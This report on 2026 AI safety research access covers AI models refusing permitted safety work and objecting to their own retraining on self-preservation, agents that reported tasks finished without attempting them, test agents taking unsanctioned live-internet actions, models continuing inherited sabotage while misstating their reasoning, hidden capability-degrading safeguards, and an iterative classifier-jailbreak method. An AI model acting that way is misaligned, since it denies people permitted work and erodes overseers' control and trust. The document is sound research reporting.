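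Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reported that AI had not caused a sustained doubling of the company's pace of development, and described outside testing as consistent with this assessment. The testing is fairly weak support, since METR had not set out to verify compliance with any particular threshold in Anthropic's policies. METR also did not try to assess Opus 5.5's alignment. It had at least been able to comment on Sol's alignment because of the incidents that OpenAI shared.

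### When outside tests reached real systems

Giving outsiders a model with fewer safeguards also has risks, which became much clearer that summer. On 4 August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed two incidents in which its models, running with reduced safeguards, had reached the public internet during cybersecurity evaluations by outside testers.

UK AISI ran one of these evaluations. It asked agents to break into a simulated network, switched off the developers' cybersecurity classifiers and allowed internet access, as was common practice for such tests. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet that targeted real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and Sol took two, both in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public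 software project and invented identities to pressure a maintainer, who refused.

AISI found no evidence of resulting harm, but it acknowledged that the margin was sometimes narrow. The figures are also weak evidence of how often this would happen elsewhere. Mythos 5 crossed the line in nine of its 43 runs, but the runs were not fully independent, because some agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind.

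Irregular, a company that tests models for OpenAI, ran the other evaluation. It meant to keep the models offline and told them they had no internet access, but a configuration error left the connection open. The fictional target happened to have the same name as a real website, and a model broke into the real one. OpenAI says the model mistook the site for part of the exercise.

Classifiers would have spoiled these tests, as they would the companies' own, so the incidents are a better argument for containment and live monitoring than for keeping safeguard-free models away from evaluators. AISI blamed part of what happened on its own set-up. Its agents had open internet access without explicit instructions about how to use it, some tasks wrongly appeared to have no permitted solution, and nobody was watching the runs live. General security monitoring flagged the activity on 28 July, three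 days after the evaluation started, and AISI contained it within about an hour.

In response, AISI now requires staff to justify internet access for each evaluation. Cyber tests previously had it by default. AISI is also building finer network controls, monitoring that can flag or block actions as they happen, and checks that each task has a legitimate solution. Irregular paused its evaluations and added safeguards to its test environment. METR (2026) reported on 31 August that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties.

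In the same post, METR also disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its API keys for public models in March and used up a substantial amount of credit. METR believes that they reached no sensitive information, but a stolen key for a safeguard-free model would give an attacker much more than free computing. METR had explained in February that it protects the access companies give it by sorting information into six levels of confidentiality, the strictest of which is restricted to certain people within METR (METR, 2026).

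In its August disclosure, OpenAI announced a review of its rules for outside testing. The review would cover how the company assesses requests for internet access or reduced safeguards, what isolation and monitoring it expects, and when testers must stop. OpenAI did not set any new requirements for testers in the announcement.

Two weeks later, OpenAI introduced stricter rules that apply to its own research. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company now requires stronger isolation for any work that runs code written by a model. OpenAI also requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools when the model is at least as capable as Sol. Staff are expected to pause an activity if they can't rule out a serious breach within 30 minutes of a top-priority alert. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules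 post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework, which sets its risk thresholds.

Outside evaluators would struggle to meet the same standard on their own. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. The first stage of monitoring reads the model's activations at every token, and OpenAI would have to run it for evaluators because they cannot see those activations. This could make evaluations less independent, since the company would be watching tests of its own model as they happened. Under its 2025 policy, OpenAI promises some assessors zero data retention, meaning it keeps no record of their requests. A monitor could raise an alert without storing the transcript, but staff who have to decide within half an hour whether an alert is real would need to read at least some of what the evaluator was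 doing.

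## AI agents that refuse safety research: the UK AI Security Institute's study

Classifiers can hinder safety research with a public model, and some Claude models from 2025 also refused the work themselves because of how Anthropic had trained them. UK AISI came across these refusals while testing whether an AI agent working as a research assistant inside an AI company would sabotage safety research, for instance by weakening a safeguard or putting a subtle bug in a monitoring tool.

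In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 (Opus 4.5 Preview). They found no confirmed sabotage by any of the four, but Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 Preview frequently refused to do safety research. UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* had reported the same pattern for the three Claude models in November 2025.

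### A simulated AI company

The researchers wanted to imitate an agent that Anthropic's staff might use internally, but they had to work from the public product. They intercepted the requests that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, sends to the company's API, and worked out which tools it gives the model and how it manages long conversations. They then built a copy and presented it to the models as "Claude Internal", a fictional version used inside Anthropic.

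The study simulated the company around the agent entirely in text. It used Petri, an open-source testing tool from Anthropic, in which a second model, called the evaluator, plays the user and makes up the result of every tool call. If the tested model opened a file of training results, for example, the evaluator invented the contents. Sonnet 4.5 was the evaluator in every test, including the tests of Sonnet 4.5 itself.

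In every scenario, the tested model had to improve, change or monitor the behaviour of an AI model, which the study calls the subject. The team varied four things:

- The purpose of the research. Safety-related purposes included making a model less inclined to preserve itself, reducing false alarms by models that report suspected wrongdoing, and changing a model's views on specific issues. General purposes included improving a model's mathematics and fixing errors in how it used tools.
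- The activity, such as generating synthetic training data, summarising experiments on different versions of a model, or choosing monitors to flag production traffic.
- The threat of replacement. In some scenarios the subject had the same name as the tested model, so the research would change the tested model itself. In others it was a separate "experimental candidate model".
- Autonomy. The tested model either helped a user interactively or received a task and worked on it alone.

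The main results come from five groups of scenarios.

| Group | Purpose | Replacement threat | Pressure from the evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Research | Safety-related | Yes | Yes |
| Safety Research, No Threat | Safety-related | No | Yes |
| General Research | General | Yes | Yes |
| General Research, No Pressure | General | Yes | No |
| General Research, No Pressure, No Threat | General | No | No |

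"Pressure" means instructions for the evaluator to look for misalignment and to get the tested model to sabotage its task secretly. To do this, the evaluator had to convince the model that the task was against its interests without making it refuse outright.

### No sabotage, many refusals

An automated grader flagged a small share of the runs as sabotage. People reviewed a sample of the flagged runs and judged every one to be a false alarm. In most of them, the model had made a less than ideal choice but had reasonably justified it. The evidence is weaker for GPT-5, because the team could read the Claude models' chain of thought but not GPT-5's. A model that sabotages research only when it is confident it won't be caught would also have passed.

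Later work gives more reason for caution. Anthropic (2026) looked for serious misbehaviour in simulations that summer, using models from six developers. It has also published case studies in which frontier models sabotaged code and falsified labels for AI monitoring. UK AISI's clean result therefore applies only to four older models in one set of scenarios.

Souly and colleagues chart the refusal rates but don't give the numbers. They describe the rates for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 Preview as high. Opus 4.1 refused much less often, and GPT-5 showed no similar pattern.

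The purpose of the research affected refusals the most. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 Preview refused safety-related work far more often than general work, though they also refused some general tasks. Removing the replacement threat made no overall difference for either kind of work. The study acknowledges that this comparison is weakened because the tested model could still infer that the research subject will eventually replace it, even if the subject is a separate model.

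Opus 4.5 Preview refused slightly less often when it was allowed to reason before answering. In some of its reasoning, it considered refusing, decided that it was overthinking the wider implications, and did the task. The researchers did not see this in Sonnet 4.5, whose refusal rate barely changed.

The number of refusals also depends on how one counts them. When the tested model refuses, the evaluator can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try another approach. If the model refuses twice and then agrees, one could report that it refused at least once, that it refused in two-thirds of its attempts, or that it complied in the last one. Someone who works with the model interactively and is willing to rephrase a request would care most about the last attempt, while someone who runs hundreds of tasks overnight would care more about the first attempt.

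### How far the refusal rates generalise

These rates don't show how often the models would refuse ordinary safety research. The team chose the safety-related purposes to provoke unusual behaviour, and based them on earlier conversations with Sonnet 4.5 and an earlier snapshot of Opus 4.5. In effect, it picked subjects that those two models were already known to react to. This probably makes their refusal rates higher than they would be for a random sample of safety research, and may exaggerate the difference between them and the other two models.

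Another problem is that the evaluator put pressure on the models. In the general scenarios, it sometimes turned a harmless task into a questionable one. For example, it changed a task about improving a model's mathematics into one about teaching models to solve homework problems instead of giving educational advice, and some models refused. Removing the pressure reduced refusals by Sonnet 4.5 but slightly increased them for Opus 4.5 Preview, so the pressure did not raise every model's refusal rate. The team removed the pressure only from the general scenarios, so the study did not measure, for any of the five groups, how often the models would have refused safety-related work if the evaluator had behaved like an ordinary colleague.

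The models may also have suspected that they were being tested. The simulation was fairly convincing when the team ran UK AISI's own everyday coding tasks through it. Opus 4.5 Preview, the best of the models tested on this, could tell the simulated transcript from a real one only 62% of the time. But the sabotage scenarios were easier to recognise, often because the stakes were much higher than in normal use.

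Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 26.5% of cases without reasoning and 36.3% with it. The figures for Opus 4.5 Preview were 12.7% and 17.1%. The researchers saw this suspicion lead to refusals, but it probably doesn't explain most refusals. Reasoning made both models mention tests more often, but Sonnet 4.5's refusals barely changed and Opus 4.5 Preview's fell. This is only indirect evidence, since a model that writes out its reasoning has more opportunities to mention a test.

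### The reasons the models gave

Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 Preview gave three main reasons for refusing. The first was that they objected to the aim of the research. They often wrote that self-preservation is valid and worth keeping in some circumstances, or that models should be able to report wrongdoing when they think it appropriate.

The models also objected to taking part in their own training. When the research was about themselves, they sometimes wrote that an AI system should not do it and that the work needed proper human approval and oversight.

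Finally, the models sometimes objected that the task was too broad and consequential, particularly if it would directly affect production models or training data. Some offered to make recommendations but left it to people at Anthropic to approve and carry out the changes.

A researcher could answer the last two objections by showing that the right people had approved the work. Approval would help less with objections to the aim, which the results suggest caused most of the refusals.

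The models may not have accurately explained why they refused. They sometimes cited their own training as the problem, yet they refused about as often when the research concerned another model. In some of the cases where they cited their training, they would probably have refused anyway and given a different reason. Refusal rates across scenarios are therefore better evidence of the cause than the models' explanations.

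### Tasks that ended before they began

In the autonomous scenarios, the tested model had a tool for reporting that it had finished. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 Preview often used this tool without attempting the task, according to an automated grader. If a model stopped working without using the tool, the evaluator sent an automatic message asking it to continue. The evaluator had to send at least five of these messages before it could go back and start a different version of the conversation.

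Repeating the request over two or three messages led some models to reconsider whether the task was harmful and begin to comply. Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 never did this because they had rarely or never refused.

The tool was the quickest way to end the session, and a model may have used it after already explaining its refusal, so using it was not necessarily a lie. But if a researcher's automated system records every such report as a completed task and nobody checks the output, missing work could enter the results as finished, much as if the model had lied. This matters more the longer agents run without supervision.

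### Refusals of the institute's everyday work

UK AISI's staff also ran into two refusals in their own research, outside the simulation. In one case, a researcher asked Sonnet 4.5, in an ordinary chat window, to help with string formatting for text that included descriptions of the study's scenarios. The model refused and wrote that it did not want to assist with research that involved deception or measured harmful capabilities.

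Another researcher was using Claude Code for a project on models' awareness of tests. The researcher wanted to edit transcripts automatically so that a model reading them would report that it was in real use, even during an evaluation. Sonnet 4.5 refused, citing concerns about tricking models and the integrity of evaluations. The researcher then wrote a file of standing instructions that answered likely questions about why the research was important, and Sonnet 4.5 complied. Opus 4.5 Preview refused even with the file.

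Souly and colleagues call these cases rare and anecdotal. The cases are still useful evidence because no evaluator was pushing the models to object. They also show that the models could refuse a safety researcher's routine task because of its subject.

How much a refusal hinders a researcher depends on whether another model can do the task. Someone who only needs text formatted can use another company's model, and GPT-5 was an obvious choice at the time. A researcher studying Sonnet 4.5 itself can't switch and has to find wording that doesn't trigger a refusal, which may affect the experiment's results.

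### When the stated purpose makes refusals more likely

*Saying “for AI safety research” made models refuse more*, an account of a small experiment from 2025, gives some reason to doubt that researchers can avoid refusals by explaining what their work is for. The experiment used models to write harmless counterparts to the requests in HarmBench, a public collection of harmful prompts for testing models. Each of the 100 items contained a harmful request and some context, and the models had to rewrite the request as a safe one of about the same length and technical level.

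Four models each received all 100 items three times, with fixed settings, to compare results with and without the words "for AI safety research". The phrase made Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro refuse more often. Gemini 2.5 Flash did not refuse but returned incomplete or lower-quality answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning on, completed the tasks.

The requested output was harmless, but the input was not, so the task differs from paraphrasing innocent text. The experiment also can't show whether the models reacted to safety research in particular or to any mention of a purpose, because that would require comparing the added phrase with others such as "for a chemistry course" or "for a software project". The models are also old, and the author describes the experiment as quick.

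It still resembles work that safety researchers often do. To train or test a detector, they need harmful requests and harmless ones that look similar. If the two kinds differ too much, the detector may learn to recognise the subject instead of the harm. A model that refuses to write the harmless versions makes this data harder to produce. A model that gives partial answers, as Gemini 2.5 Flash did, may do more damage, because researchers can easily count refusals but have to read the answers to notice that they are incomplete.

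UK AISI's scenarios also included generating training data and choosing monitors. Refusal rates differed between activities, but the researchers found no clear pattern. Their results don't show that agents object to building detectors more than to other safety work.

The experience with Claude Code seems to suggest the opposite, since an explanation led Sonnet 4.5 to comply. Perhaps the file helped because it addressed the model's specific objections, while a short label may only have drawn attention to a sensitive subject. This is only a guess, based on one case and one small experiment. A researcher could start by describing the task plainly and add a detailed justification if the model objects.

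### Why insiders meet these refusals too

The researcher who ran the paraphrasing experiment was confident that Anthropic's staff use Claude for all kinds of safety research, and complained that the public Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not let outsiders do the same. The difference may be smaller than this suggests for trained refusals. They are part of the model's weights, so an Anthropic researcher who uses the production version gets the same refusals as an academic.

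The refusals in UK AISI's study appear to come from the models' training. The models gave reasons specific to each task, sometimes reversed a decision while reasoning, and sometimes complied after a reminder, none of which a classifier that blocks requests would do. UK AISI also designed its scenarios to represent work inside an AI company, so the study applies at least as much to the agents insiders use as to the public product.

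Insiders may have less freedom than outside researchers to switch models. An academic can move from Claude to GPT-5 in an afternoon, but an Anthropic employee whose internal tools all run on Claude may not be able to.

But insiders have options that outsiders don't. If a production model refuses, they may be able to use a helpful-only version. That might not solve the problem completely, because training a model to answer harmful requests does not necessarily remove its objections to changing another model's values. They can also report the problem to the people who train the next model. Outsiders can rewrite their instructions, as the UK AISI researcher did, or use another model.

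It is unclear whether Anthropic intended any of these refusals. Teaching a model to care about oversight and be wary of deception could easily make it suspicious of research on those subjects, even if no one trained it to refuse safety researchers.

### What changed in later models

UK AISI repeated its tests on newer models with a larger set of 297 scenarios, in which the models carried out whole tasks on their own. It published the results on 27 April 2026 in *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*. They were very different from the earlier results, with pre-release versions of Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 almost never refusing to help with safety research.

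UK AISI does not explain why refusals fell from frequent to almost none. It had revised its scenarios since the first study, so the two sets of results are not strictly comparable. The newer models could also reliably distinguish the tests from real use when asked. Still, the drop is probably too large to come only from the different scenarios.

Anthropic had begun to report on the problem by then. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, has a separate section on refusals to assist with AI safety research and development. Another Anthropic card covers these refusals in its alignment assessment, next to a test of whether the model favours itself. That placement suggests that the company treats them as a question about the model's character and not as a safeguard against misuse.

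If Anthropic trained the refusals out, people outside the company benefited too, because everyone who uses the released model gets the change without applying for an exemption.

Despite the improvement, outsiders may still be limited in which Claude models they can use for some safety research. Soon after these tests, Anthropic launched Fable 5 with classifiers that limit work on frontier model development. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* calls the border between that work and safety research extremely blurry.

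A model that never refuses is also not necessarily more trustworthy. In a new test in UK AISI's second study, a model took over a task that another model had begun to sabotage. The test measured whether it would correct the damage or continue the sabotage.

| Model | Actively continued the sabotage |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% |

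Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 both had refusal rates near zero, yet they were at opposite ends of this table. When the earlier history contained reasoning about sabotage and Mythos Preview continued the sabotage, its reasoning differed from what it told the user 65% of the time, compared with 5–8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. UK AISI did not know why. The situation is artificial because none of the models began sabotage on its own, but an agent in a real company could inherit another agent's unfinished work.

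### When a refusal may be right

Some of the refusals in the first study look reasonable. An unsupervised model with access to production training data arguably should stop before making a change that affects millions of users. A company would want a careful new employee in the same position to offer recommendations and ask a person to approve the change. The agents at OpenAI in 2026 erred in the opposite direction by working around their sandboxes.

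A request can also sound like safety research without being safe. Someone who asks for data to train a model to report wrongdoing less often may want to reduce false alarms, or may want a model that won't report fraud. Changing a model's views on controversial issues could correct a bias or create one. The request alone often doesn't contain enough information for a model to distinguish these cases.

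An open refusal is also much less harmful than sabotage. If Sonnet 4.5 refuses to write training data, the researcher knows and can get the data elsewhere. If a model agrees and then writes bad data on purpose, the researcher may train another model on it. Under the constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026, Claude may decline all or part of a task, but it should be open about not helping and must not secretly hold back effort on work it has accepted.

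People need to be able to correct a model's values, even when the model objects. The models in UK AISI's study objected most to research on subjects such as self-preservation, where a mistake in training could be especially dangerous. If a model has acquired a harmful tendency to protect itself, its objections to removing that tendency are poor evidence that researchers should leave it alone.

Refusals matter more as agents take over more of the work. A manager can reassign a task that an employee refuses. But if a company's training system depends on agents built from a single model, and that model refuses to help retrain itself, there may be nobody else who can do the job quickly. An open refusal would then delay the correction almost as much as sabotage, although the company would at least know the cause.

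Safety researchers disagree about whether a model may refuse to help with safety research. Some think it may object but should then help. Others think it may refuse as long as it neither deceives anyone nor interferes with the people who do the work instead. Allowing refusal is workable while people can still retrain a model without its help, but harder to defend if they cannot. A company that allows it should therefore keep another way to do the work, such as a model that almost never refuses, with classifiers to guard against misuse.

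Neither view justifies refusing to format text because the text describes a safety test. In that case, the model was not asked to deceive anyone or change another system, and refusing protected nobody.

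## Claude Fable 5's limits on AI development work

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it added a restriction on "frontier LLM development", meaning work on building the most advanced large language models. If Fable's safeguards classified a request as this kind of work, the model would give a weaker answer than it could have, without the user knowing. A researcher who is openly refused at least knows to look for help elsewhere, but one who unknowingly received a weaker answer would not know to do so. Anthropic gave up the secrecy within two days but kept the restriction.

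The policy was on page 13 of the system card, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* (2026). Anthropic gave three examples of the AI development work the policy covered: pretraining pipelines (the software that prepares text and feeds it to a model in its first and largest stage of training), systems that spread training across many processors, and the design of chips for machine learning.

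*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* points out that Anthropic's launch post did not mention any of this. In the post, Anthropic listed cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation as the areas where Opus 4.8 would take over, and promised to tell users whenever that happened. Someone who read only the post would have concluded that Fable had no hidden limits.

### How Anthropic planned to weaken the answers

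The system card named three methods as examples but did not specify which of them Fable used. The simplest is prompt modification, which means changing the text the model receives. For instance, Anthropic could add a hidden instruction to keep the answer general.

A steering vector is a list of numbers that a company adds to a model's activations while the model writes. The company can make one by recording the activations for a set of expert answers and a set of superficial ones, averaging each set, and subtracting the expert average from the superficial one. In a toy model with two activations, the expert answers might average (4, 1) and the superficial ones (2, 2), so the steering vector is (−2, 1). If the activations for a new request are (5, 3), adding half of the vector changes them to (4, 3.5) and pushes the answer towards the superficial kind.

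The last method, parameter-efficient fine-tuning, trains a small number of extra weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. For example, a matrix with 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns has 100 million weights. A common version of the technique changes that matrix by adding the product of two smaller ones, 10,000 by 8 and 8 by 10,000, which have 160,000 weights in total. The extra weights take little storage, and a company can use them for flagged requests alone.

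Users would have struggled to detect any of these methods. They cannot see a modified prompt, and the other two methods affect only the quality of the text, which varies anyway. Log-probabilities might have revealed that the model had changed, but Anthropic's API does not return them.

Anthropic expected the methods to make Fable less useful for frontier development but otherwise to have little effect on its behaviour. The card described weaker help, not deliberate errors. Some users still feared that Fable might sabotage their code, and they could not have told sabotage from a weakened answer or an ordinary mistake.

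The secrecy would also have undermined research on sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. If an outsider found that Fable did badly on AI research tasks, the cause might have been sandbagging or the safeguard. Anthropic's staff could have found out which by running the same tasks with the safeguard off. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* compares the policy to the scheming AI that safety researchers worry about, which appears to help while quietly holding back, although in this case Anthropic had made the decision rather than the model.

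### What 0.03% of traffic means

Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The share of requests affected at those organisations could have been much higher. If 0.1% of organisations sent 0.1% of the traffic and accounted for all the affected requests, Fable would have weakened its responses to 30% of their requests.

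AI developers probably use the model more than the average customer does. If that same 0.1% sent 1% of the traffic, the share would be 3%. These figures are illustrative because Anthropic did not publish the traffic of the organisations concerned, but they show why an AI researcher could learn very little from an average over all customers.

### The backlash and the apology

Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that criticism began within hours of the launch. Nathan Lambert, who researches open models, called the hidden loss of access "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, thought it greatly strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Behnam Neyshabur, who used to co-lead Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist, complained that the policy would also hold back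 people who develop AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease.

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who had joined Anthropic a month earlier, reacted more mildly. He praised the model but thought its safeguards in general were "a little too trigger-happy" at launch.

Anthropic apologised on 10 June. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson told *Fortune*. From that week, flagged requests about frontier AI development would go to Opus 4.8 instead, with a notice to the user, as flagged requests about cybersecurity and biology already did. The API would also return a reason for each refusal.

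The notice was less obvious to people who ran automated tests. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, Claude Code recorded the change of model in a separate log entry and not in the answer, so evaluators had to search the logs to find out which tasks Opus 4.8 had answered. Under the original policy, there would have been no such entry.

Anthropic revised the system card on 11 June, replacing the 0.03% estimate with a statement that the classifiers should not affect the vast majority of AI development or research. The company also warned that false positives would increase, so the new filter presumably affected more traffic than the old one, but nobody outside Anthropic can tell how much more.

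### Why a visible filter blocks more

Anthropic's developer account on X, ClaudeDevs, explained why the company hid the safeguards at first, as reported in *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*. Attackers can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. An invisible one can have a narrower target. Anthropic wanted to release Fable quickly and with very few false positives, and hiding the safeguard let it do both.

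Attackers can use visible classifier flags to find jailbreaks. UK AISI had recently published a method called boundary-point jailbreaking, which found prompts that get past Anthropic's classifiers across many different requests. The only feedback it requires is whether the classifier flagged each attempt. A program can start with a blocked prompt, send many variations, keep the ones that come closest to passing, and vary those again, using the flags to decide what to try next.

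If the system never flags anything and the answers just get somewhat worse, the program has no clear signal to follow. Someone would have to judge the quality of every answer, which is slow and unreliable. A company that shows its flags therefore needs a wider margin of safety, so it has to also block requests that are close to the forbidden kind, some of which will be harmless.

This argument seems to apply even more strongly to cyberattacks and biological weapons, yet Anthropic used visible fallbacks for both. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* points out this difference but doesn't explain it. One possible explanation is that hidden weakening would be dangerous in cybersecurity, because a defender might trust a poor security review and leave a vulnerability unfixed. But a safety researcher might also trust a poor answer, and a monitor built on it could fail.

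Commenters on the essay also disagreed about how well secrecy would have worked against a determined state. One argued that Chinese developers would study the pattern for a few hours and then treat a weakened answer like an ordinary refusal. Another replied that someone who has never seen Fable's best work on AI research may not recognise a worse version of it. Both have a point, but much of this work produces measurable results, such as how fast a training run goes, so a large laboratory could compare Fable's code with code from other models. An academic with one project and little computing power would find that comparison much harder. The secrecy would therefore probably have misled honest outsiders more than the developers it was meant to slow down.

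Hidden errors are also harder to correct. Anthropic's earlier filters blocked many harmless requests and became more precise partly because users saw the blocks and complained. Under the original policy, users could not have reported a false positive because they would not have known about it. Anthropic could also have widened the safeguard without anyone outside the company noticing. After the change, Anthropic asked users to report mistakes through a feedback command in Claude Code, a button in its apps, or an appeal form for API requests.

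Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), a detailed commentary on the system card, defends the restriction but not the secrecy. Mowshowitz argues that downgrading 0.3% of requests openly would be better than downgrading 0.03% secretly, if the secrecy makes users worry about at least 3% of their requests. The percentages are only illustrations, but the reasoning is convincing, because researchers have reason to doubt every surprising result if a fallback could be hidden, whereas a researcher who sees a fallback loses one answer from the better model.

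### Why limit AI development at all

Anthropic made the filter visible, but whether it should have one remained an open question. The company's main reason for the filter was safety. In February 2026, it had written that it might speed up other developers who would build equally risky systems without equally good safeguards, and it repeated this concern in the system card. It said it was uncertain how severe the risk was.

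Anthropic also wanted to enforce its terms, which ban using Claude to build competing models. The ban alone mostly restrains developers who are willing to follow it. A classifier also stops some who aren't, including people Anthropic can't identify because they use ordinary accounts.

*After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that a spokesperson also cited national security as a reason for the limits. The US and its allies have better chips than their adversaries, and software that gets the most out of them. Anthropic did not want those adversaries to use Claude to improve their own chips. This explains why the filter covers chip design, but it is a weak reason to restrict an American university that studies how to make pretraining safer.

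In the same system card, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5, which has the same weights as Fable 5, was not close to replacing Anthropic's researchers, and that AI had not caused a sustained doubling of the company's pace of progress. Mowshowitz notices a tension between this assessment and the safety argument for the limits. The two are compatible, because a model can help a rival considerably without doubling anyone's speed. But the less a model speeds up development, the less safety Anthropic gains by withholding its help, and the more weight the harm to legitimate research should carry.

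The restriction also has an obvious commercial motive, since it makes catching up harder for other companies. Mowshowitz considers it legitimate for Anthropic to protect its product from competitors, whatever the mix of motives. Critics objected more to Anthropic presenting the restriction as purely about safety.

Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the research group Fast.ai, proposed the opposite policy, in which the company with the best model agrees not to use it for frontier AI research but gives everyone else access to it. The leader would then stop advancing, and the others could catch up. Under Anthropic's policy, the leader keeps its best tool for building the next model and denies it to everyone else.

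Howard's proposal would reduce the concentration of power, but it might not slow overall AI development. Several companies are close to the frontier, and each could use the best model to pass the leader. Each new leader would then have to accept the same restriction, which would require an agreement that did not exist. Anthropic's later 14-day wait before it uses a new model for capabilities research is a small step toward his proposal.

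Meanwhile, Anthropic's staff kept using the model for research. The system card's examples of internal work with Mythos 5 include investigating a new way to steer a model and translating the prompts for a safety evaluation, both kinds of work that outsiders also do.

*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* describes two dangers in these limits. The first is that a small group of people at one company decided overnight that a whole field of research belonged in the same category as cyberattacks and bioterrorism. The second is that if the best models really do speed up AI research, withholding them helps that company stay ahead. In *Anthropic walks back silently nerfing AI researchers* (2026), Lambert argues that science cannot advance inside one organisation because it depends on independent people testing each other's ideas.

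Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the new visibility but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals. Lambert asked for a narrower change, a programme that gives academics and non-profit researchers access without the safeguards. If Anthropic is worried about careless or hostile developers, Lambert's proposal would address this concern better, because the company could check who the researchers are and keep the filter for everyone else.

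### The ban on building competing models

The filter enforces a much older rule in Anthropic's consumer terms. The terms, as quoted in *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* in June 2026, forbid people to use Anthropic's services to build anything that competes with them, including by creating or training "any artificial intelligence or machine learning algorithms or models".

On a narrow reading of this clause, training a model breaks the terms only if the result competes with Claude, while on a broad reading, training any model counts as competing. The essay takes the broad reading and calls the clause absurdly broad, because it could forbid almost any AI research.

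A doctoral student who asks Claude to help train a small detector for deceptive answers would comply with the clause on the narrow reading, because nobody would buy the detector instead of Claude, but would violate it on the broad one. The narrow reading fits the clause's purpose better. Anthropic also says its filter should not affect the vast majority of AI research, which suggests it does not object to most such work. A cautious university lawyer still might not want to rely on that.

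The filter and the clause do not restrict exactly the same work. The student's detector would probably not trigger a classifier that looks for pretraining pipelines and chip designs, even if the detector violated the terms. A safety researcher who edits a pretraining pipeline might trigger the classifier without competing with anyone.

### Where safety research meets frontier development

Anthropic's examples of restricted work are all about building large models, but safety research often uses the same code. Some researchers try to make models safer by removing dangerous biology texts from the data before pretraining, and they have to write a pretraining pipeline to test the idea. Others change the later stages of training to make a model more honest, and they need the same training software as someone who wants to make it better at mathematics.

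*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* puts interpretability research close to the boundary too. A classifier has to decide from the conversation and the files, which may not reveal why someone is doing the work. Even an honest statement of purpose would not help much, because a competitor could write the same statement.

The classifier could therefore be accurate by Anthropic's definition and still block safety research, because blocking a safety request that involves frontier training would not count as a false positive. A more precise classifier would help someone who asks about an old paper, but someone whose safety project consists of training a large model would still need an exemption.

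### What outside researchers reported

Researchers outside the company described their experiences in posts and comments during the summer. Most of these accounts come from people with a reason to complain, and none measures how often the filter blocked safety research.

The first accounts also cover only a short period. Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* reports that Anthropic suspended access to Fable on 12 June because of the US export controls. Montti's (2026) *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards* reports that the model was back by 1 July. The hidden safeguard was therefore in place for about two days, and users had hardly tried the visible one before the suspension.

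Even those two days discouraged some people from using Fable. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* describes conversations with many of the writer's friends who do safety research. Almost none of them could tell whether their work would trigger the safeguard, so they were extremely hesitant to use Fable. The essay also cites Nick Cammarata, an interpretability researcher, as an example. These people lost the use of the model even if it never weakened any of their answers.

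The most direct reports are in the replies to *Model access for third-parties*. One commenter said Apollo Research had no access to Fable without its strict AI research classifiers. Another reply came from the researcher who had complained about Opus 4.8's cybersecurity safeguards, apparently from Redwood Research, which works on AI control. This researcher understood that Fable's safeguards caused problematic refusals across a broader range of the group's work.

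A METR employee wrote that being permanently subject to Fable's safeguards would be pretty bad for METR's ability to measure AI research skills. METR would learn nothing about Fable from any task that went to Opus 4.8 instead. The employee did not say whether METR was subject to the safeguards. Anthropic's system card reports that METR tested Mythos 5 before the release, but that does not show what access it had afterwards.

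Other reports show that it is hard to tell which filter caused a block. The Forethought researcher who was blocked fairly often was sure that neither the cybersecurity nor the AI-development safeguard was the cause, and blamed the biology filter for some of the blocks. Another block followed a question about a Forethought article's claim that the human brain is undertrained. The commenter first suspected a filter on self-improving AI, but someone replied that it might have been the biology filter.

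A few commenters described blocks on ordinary machine-learning questions. One had asked why a 2012 reinforcement learning paper had led to so little further work. Another was checking the mathematics in a published preprint when Opus 4.8 took over. That commenter thought the work was high quality and would not have noticed the change without the notice. The fallback did little harm in that case, but the remark suggests that users would rarely have detected a hidden fallback.

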